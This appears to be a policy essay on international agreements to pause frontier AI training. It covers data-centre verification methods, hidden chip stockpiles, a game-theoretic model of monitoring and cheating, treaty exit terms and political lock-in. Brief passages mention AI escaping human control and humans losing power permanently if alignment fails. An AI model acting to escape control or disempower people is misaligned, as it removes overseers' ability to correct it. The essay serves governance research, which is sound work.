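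One way to prevent secret training in a declared data centre is to slow the connections between its racks of chips. Racks that train a model together exchange huge updates, while racks that serve customers mostly send and receive text. At one byte per weight, an update for a model with a trillion weights is about a terabyte. If inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending one update would take about 28 hours. Developers could partly get around the limit with methods that exchange less data, such as those used to train Covenant-72B, but nobody knows how well these would work at the largest scale.

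Inspectors could also record the traffic going in and out of the racks and rerun a random sample of the computations on a separate machine. If the declared model produces the same answers from the same inputs, those computations were genuine. When inspectors check a fraction f of the computations, the chance that they catch at least one of n false ones is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

Checking one in a thousand would therefore give a 95% chance of catching a developer that faked 3,000 of them. It is harder to decide who should control the separate machine. If the inspectors control it, it might leak customers' conversations or a company's methods, but if the inspected country does, the inspectors can't be sure that the country hasn't tampered with it.

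A third method is to erase the racks' memory regularly and reload only approved models, so that a secret training run can't accumulate progress. In an early test by the company Amodo Design, erasing one rack in a way that inspectors could confirm took about a day, which is too slow for a busy data centre. Engineers have suggested ways to do it in less than an hour.

Alexander says the technology Plan A needs would take one to two years to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that many of the essential systems do not exist yet, according to the plan's own assessment. Alexander's estimate is thus a forecast of how fast engineers can build and test new equipment, and rival governments would still have to examine that equipment before they trusted it.

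Governments can start this work before they agree on anything. The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to set up a consortium that would build prototypes, test them on real hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without those countries' help. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that such research makes more agreements possible because it lowers the cost of verification and eases worries about security, but expects detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as AI in weapons, to remain much harder to agree on.

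### What a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers know their customers. According to a more detailed estimate quoted in a comment on the project's *Plan A*, if China began hiding chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is an 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of a higher share.

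At half their maximum speed, 1.5 million H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about 37 hours. A hidden project with that many chips could train most of the Claude models of 2026 in under two days each. This would ruin the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because everyone who obeyed it would stop advancing while the hidden project continued. Plan A could survive the same number of missing chips, because its legal developers keep advancing until the mid-2030s, and the hidden project would start behind them with far fewer chips.

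The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. An important assumption is that an intelligence explosion goes about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power. The authors' 80% interval for this figure is 3.5 to 8. Suppose the explosion would take a leading developer six months, and that the same rule holds for larger cuts. A hidden project would then need this long, in years:

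| Hidden project's computing power, compared with the leading developer's | 3.5 times slower per tenfold cut | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| One fiftieth | 4.2 | 10.5 | 17 |
| One hundredth | 6.1 | 18 | 32 |

On the central estimate, the project needs a decade only if it has about a fiftieth of the leading developer's computing power or less. If the leading developer owned a fifth of the world's chips, a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips would have about one thirteenth as many as the developer and would need less than four years. This is only a rough check on the authors' model, but it shows that "more than a decade" is not a safe lower limit.

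Better algorithms could also shorten the time. Because a hidden project can copy published methods but not chips, Plan A would have legal developers advance mainly by adding chips, while regulators banned the most dangerous new methods. One reader asked what would stop a secret project from using the banned methods anyway. Another, in a discussion with the AI Futures Project, wanted governments to forbid researchers to share any advances. One Plan A author was open to this if governments had the will, but worried that it would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Secrecy would not necessarily prevent cheating either. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, as that second reader suggested, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

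A completely new AI design might need much less computing power than past trends suggest. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that such sudden improvements have been rare, at least among methods that work with far fewer chips than the leading developers have. Spreading the work over ordinary devices is less of a worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could use in secret.

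### Objections to the deal itself

Because Plan A lets chips accumulate, its collapse could be more dangerous than the race it replaced. Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Banned algorithms accumulate too, since companies may invent and publish methods that nobody is allowed to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt them all almost at once, and Davidson thinks it might reach superintelligence within a week. The number of companies and countries able to do this grows over time.

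Plan A would put new data centres where either side could destroy them, a proposal Mowshowitz also cites in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. This works only if a country notices a breach and acts within days. The AI Futures Project suggests studying a version of Plan A that limits the number of chips instead of the algorithms, and says it would also be easier to enforce. One supporter of that version thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

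*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives the two countries the power to destroy each other's data centres but no procedure for settling smaller disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a compromise. The essay argues that neither country would risk so much of its economy over such disputes. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project was dangerous. A country might also destroy the data centres for unrelated reasons, for example because its economy depended on AI less than its rival's did.

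One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and that the team would welcome a better procedure. That is a fair comparison of outcomes, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign. Friedman similarly argues that inspectors can find out whether a country has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or relative power change.

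China might also not want a deal. The plan assumes that China will be behind and afraid of falling further behind. The essay notes that the American lead is only about eight months, and that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. Plan A's author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but argued that the United States would then have more.

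### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan uses game theory to ask how long a joint pause could hold if both countries would cheat whenever it benefited them. Each country scores 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater scores 3.2 and the other scores 0.6. Without inspections, both countries would race, although both would prefer a joint pause.

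Suppose inspectors discover secret work at an average rate of m findings a month, and that a finding is useful only if it comes within a response window of w months. The chance of discovering the cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). The other country responds by restarting its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$2.5 \ge 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) + 3.2\,e^{-mw}$$

which means that

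$$m \ge \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0} \approx 0.383$$

Here ξ measures the temptation to cheat. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating.

The countries also have to be willing to accept the monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring that produces m findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. This upper limit equals the minimum needed for deterrence when the window is 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, no level of monitoring would both deter cheating and be acceptable to both countries.

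Gan sets the window equal to the time the country behind would need to catch up in secret, using the same catch-up model as for a one-country pause. The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips and a secret programme that begins later runs faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
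| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. The next table gives the last month in which cooperation is possible at other monitoring costs, and for cases where the country that discovers cheating needs time to restart.

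| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart after one month | Restart after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As assumed | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never possible | Never possible | Never possible |

The figure of 31.8 months in the first row comes from the length of the planned 36-month pause. After 31.8 months, the pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

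In Gan's model, the growth in chips has the largest effect on how quickly the window for cooperation closes. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9. If an agreement stopped the growth, the window would not shrink, which is another argument for limiting chips under Plan A. Cheaper monitoring would also extend the window. By the formula, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 17% by month 24 for cooperation to remain possible then. If the countries also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors could confirm it, cooperation would remain possible until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

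An agreement is harder when the two countries have equal computing power. The country behind would then need only 4.4 months to catch up, less than the required 6.89, so the two could never begin an agreement at the assumed cost, though they could at half that cost. Chip controls that keep China's computing power well below America's may therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, even if they make China less willing to negotiate one.

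Monitoring can also be enough to deter cheating without giving much protection if a country cheats anyway. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring would have only a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time. On Gan's figures, that is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated because it misjudged its chances, or cared more about winning than Gan assumes, would succeed about two times in three. To hold its chance of success to 10%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for.

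### A window that opens late

In another version of the game, the agreement is impossible at first and becomes possible later. The main version assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but in Gan's simulations of the same scenario, the chance is 80% if they race from the start of the pause. At 80%, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter cheating, however good the inspections were.

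Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive. After 6.1 months the threat becomes believable, and at the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold until month 10.4. An agreement can therefore be unworkable at the start without having come too late, but a government would need some other reason to trust its rival for the first six months, such as a shared fear of losing control of AI. Lower danger doesn't necessarily help. If racing at full speed carried a 25% risk, the threat would be believable from the start, but the countries would gain so little by cooperating that the agreement could last only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the monitoring cost.

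Gan calls these dates conditional boundaries, "not estimated treaty lifetimes", and counts them from the first day of a pause that nobody has agreed to. Gan had no evidence for how much countries value survival or control of AI, and chose those figures for illustration. The game has no false alarms, and it treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the simulation the original leader would still finish first after restarting. It also leaves out the destruction of data centres, which could make cheating less attractive. The result that carries over to real negotiations is that the time to respond can shrink while the visible gap between the countries stays the same. Plan A's pause would last about five years, so the plan needs a way to deal with this.

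### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

International statements about AI have become more urgent, but they contain few obligations. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China did not sign. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

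Chinese officials have also begun to speak more openly about the danger. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay is some evidence that China might see a need for a deal, though it is not an offer to negotiate.

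The timetable for an agreement is already tight. If engineers started now and needed one to two years, the verification technology would be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Negotiations could run at the same time, but if they began in December 2026 and took 30 months, as the SALT talks did, they would end in mid-2029. In Plan A's scenario, the two countries also make their deal in 2029, but its authors now expect that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the plan would start up to two years after the most important deadline for a pause.

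An agreement would take effect sooner if it didn't have to begin with a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Since Chinese developers learn much from American ones, he expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too. The United States would lose some of its lead while waiting for China to respond.

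### How an agreement should end

Governments may be more willing to sign if they know how they can leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit terms of earlier treaties, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None listed conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would end. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country could withdraw.

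Finke recommends that limits on training last for five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing them, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits for another two years or end them. Deferring the question makes the agreement easier to sign, because experts do not yet agree on what would make stronger AI safe. It also means a country could sign without knowing what it would later have to accept.

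A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to compete. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. The notice period would need to be shorter if data centres could be built faster. It is already short for a treaty, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in one survey required at least four months' notice.

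If the pause has a fixed end date, a country in Gan's game gains nothing by starting a secret programme in the last few months, because the pause would end before it could catch up. But Finke warns that companies that expect the limits to lapse would use the final months to prepare for a race, and would have a strong reason to lobby against renewal.

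## Lock-in through dependence on AI and loss of political support

Governments might become unwilling to restrain AI even while they can still find the chips and inspect the data centres. Voters might rely on AI at work, armies might have built their plans around it, and AI companies might have gained great influence over legislators. A lack of political will is often temporary, but knowing how societies get stuck with choices they could in principle reverse helps to identify when it will last.

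### How an early lead becomes permanent

A process is path-dependent if early events, including accidents, affect where it ends up. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example. In the early 1870s, the makers of a typewriter arranged its keys partly to stop the metal typebars from jamming. By 1880 Americans had only about 5,000 machines with this keyboard, and inventors were finding ways to do without typebars. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

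David gave three reasons why QWERTY became locked in. First, typists' training had to match their employers' machines. Second, the more people used QWERTY, the cheaper it became for the next person to adopt it. Third, manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) modelled the process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a forerunner of his much-cited 1989 article. Suppose people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each person gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer or 3 from the other, plus 2 for every earlier user of the one they choose. People who prefer B therefore give up 7 by choosing A, so they still choose B when A is three users ahead, a lead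 worth 6. Once A is four ahead, its lead is worth 8, and everybody chooses A from then on.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins the whole market | Average number of further users before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 15 |
| 2 | 75% | 12 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

An online explanation, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, calls the decisive lead "a point of no return". But the point depends on how strong the intervention is, as with Davis's falling ball. When A is four ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose B, but when A is 20 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 33. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology the market has excluded, while large ones can drive out the winner.

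### Whether people are really stuck

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with bad technologies. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had cited a US Navy experiment in which retrained typists recovered the cost of their training within ten days. But in *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis point out that August Dvorak, who designed the rival keyboard, supervised the experiment. They also reject the claim that the VHS video format beat a better one, Betamax, through an early lead. Betamax had a two-year head start, and buyers preferred VHS because its tapes recorded for longer.

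They argue that a lasting choice is a market failure only if people could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it. Arthur's model leaves out some of the ways to reach it, such as the owner of a better technology paying people to adopt it early, or buyers anticipating what others will use.

This warning applies to AI, because if most firms use AI and would hate to give it up, they may simply find it valuable. But Liebowitz and Margolis limit their argument to markets. They note that people living under a despot have no enforceable way to pay the ruler to leave, even if everyone could gain from the deal, so bad political arrangements might last a long time. Restraining AI is also a political choice. Billions of people might be safer if training stopped, but they have no practical way to pool money to compensate the companies and investors who would lose.

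### Institutions that could outlast their founders

Most political arrangements have eventually ended. Rulers die, officials change sides, and later generations want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove these sources of change.

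With AGI, the founders of an institution could preserve an AI that holds their values and can judge new cases, whereas a constitution leaves later readers to argue about what its authors meant. Error correction and copies in many places would protect the AI from damage. AI systems would also do the work of officials and soldiers, who might have ambitions of their own. If the values of some systems drifted, the institution could reset those systems or have many systems vote on important decisions. If five systems each had a 10% chance of misjudging a case and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Copies of a single model might all make the same mistake, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using systems with slightly different backgrounds.

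Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They claim that this would be feasible, but not that it is likely. In their view, it also requires people to solve the alignment problem, and humans could lose power permanently if they fail to solve it and keep building stronger AI.

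A much less durable regime could still cause an intervention on AI to fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would need fewer human supporters. If a government used these armies and bureaucracies to resist restraint for just ten years, a limit on AI training could stop being technically feasible in that time.

### How dependence on AI could build up

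Investment is already creating some resistance to change. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how expensive, long-lived infrastructure becomes costly to alter once built. Barnett says that investors in new data centres are counting on AI to keep improving. A halt to training would therefore disappoint them even if customers could keep using existing models. But chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so this resistance would weaken unless companies kept investing.

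Firms and armed forces adopt AI partly because their rivals do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that do not, and that states face similar pressure from military competitors. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which would make it harder to do without AI later.

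Some dependence on AI was already visible in June 2026, when security experts objected to the withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models, but the government had still been able to order the withdrawal. A ban on training stronger models would meet less opposition of this kind, because nobody would depend on those models yet.

AI companies will probably lobby against a ban. Barnett notes that the people who lead these companies tend to be those who believe most in the benefits of advanced AI, and that one company has apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. He still considers company influence reversible. Kulveit and colleagues cite tobacco as an example of corporate influence, and its history partly supports him. Governments eventually restricted smoking, but the industry delayed them for decades. With AI, a delay of even a few years could last longer than a limit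 on training.

### Losing the means to act

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could lose influence while still wanting restraint on AI. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and states need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of this work, governments and companies could ignore the public without serious consequences. To a lesser degree, this already happens in some oil-rich states, where governments that live on oil revenue need less cooperation from their citizens.

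The obvious remedies could make matters worse. A government might tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would depend on the government more than it depended on them. It might protect the public from AI propaganda, but only by gaining more control over what people can say. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to win favourable laws, which would make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible" even if no AI seizes power, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

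This argument rests on incentives whose strength nobody has measured. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A ban on training would interrupt that progress, though existing models could continue to replace human work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. These figures could show a trend, but nobody knows what level would be too high.

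### Use and concern can grow together

Public opinion in 2026 does not suggest that people who live with AI stop wanting limits on it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view in a September poll, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The concern was bipartisan. AP-NORC, which published the poll, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Fewer than half thought it was highly important to compete with China.

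Several states have also passed laws despite the AI companies' influence. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027, along with reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

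However, the poll's main question did not mention the downsides of a ban, so people who want slower progress might not accept them. The state laws require disclosure and audits but do not limit training. At the national level, Trump rejected a slowdown even though 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Even so, the evidence shows that elections and legislatures can still turn concern about AI into law, so the United States has not reached the kind of lock-in that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

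### When lost will becomes a point of no return

Political scientists have long observed that governments act in bursts. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and the politics are favourable. This policy window can close quickly, so a proposal begun after it opens may be finished too late. In 2023 the researcher Oliver Guest introduced a related term for AI, the "risk awareness moment". After such a moment, concern about extreme risks is high enough among the people who matter that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown drew attention to the problem but did not open a window for binding federal limits.

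A rough calculation shows how political and technical deadlines combine. Suppose policy windows open at random, λ times a year on average, and that each stays open long enough for a government to commit itself. If an intervention will become technically impossible in T years and takes L years to put into effect, the chance that a window opens in time is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda(T-L)}$$

At the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress, a limit on training might last another 3.3 years. The chances are then:

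| Lead time once a window opens | One window every four years | One window every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7% | 14% |
| 2 years | 28% | 48% |
| 6 months | 50% | 75% |

Cutting the lead time from two years to six months helps about as much as doubling the number of windows. Governments can do much of the preparation, such as testing inspection methods and drafting laws, while a ban is still unpopular. The calculation may be too optimistic, because the event that frightens the public could also make intervention impossible. For example, if criminals caused a disaster with a stolen model, governments might not want to control the model until it was too late to do so.

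A loss of political will is therefore a point of no return in two situations. In the first, will may well return, but probably not before the technical deadline. With a six-month lead time, a government that wants even odds of a political window opening in time has almost reached that point if windows open every four years, and will reach it in about 17 months if they open every two. In the second, the technical deadline may be far away, but windows no longer open, or no longer matter, because those in power can ignore everyone else. An unpopular proposal, a hostile president or a successful lobbying campaign is not enough by itself to create a point of no return.

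### If institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

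If they are right, firms and governments will take longer to become dependent on AI, and people will have more time to protect their influence over both. But reform would be slow for the same reason. An agency that needs ten years to adopt AI may also need years to learn how to regulate it, which would use up some of the extra time.

Slow adoption of AI helps a limit on training much less. Better algorithms can spread among a few thousand researchers, and one company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, even if hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption could even make a training limit less likely to come in time. If AI affects daily life later, the public alarm that makes a limit politically possible may also come later, while the technical deadline stays the same.
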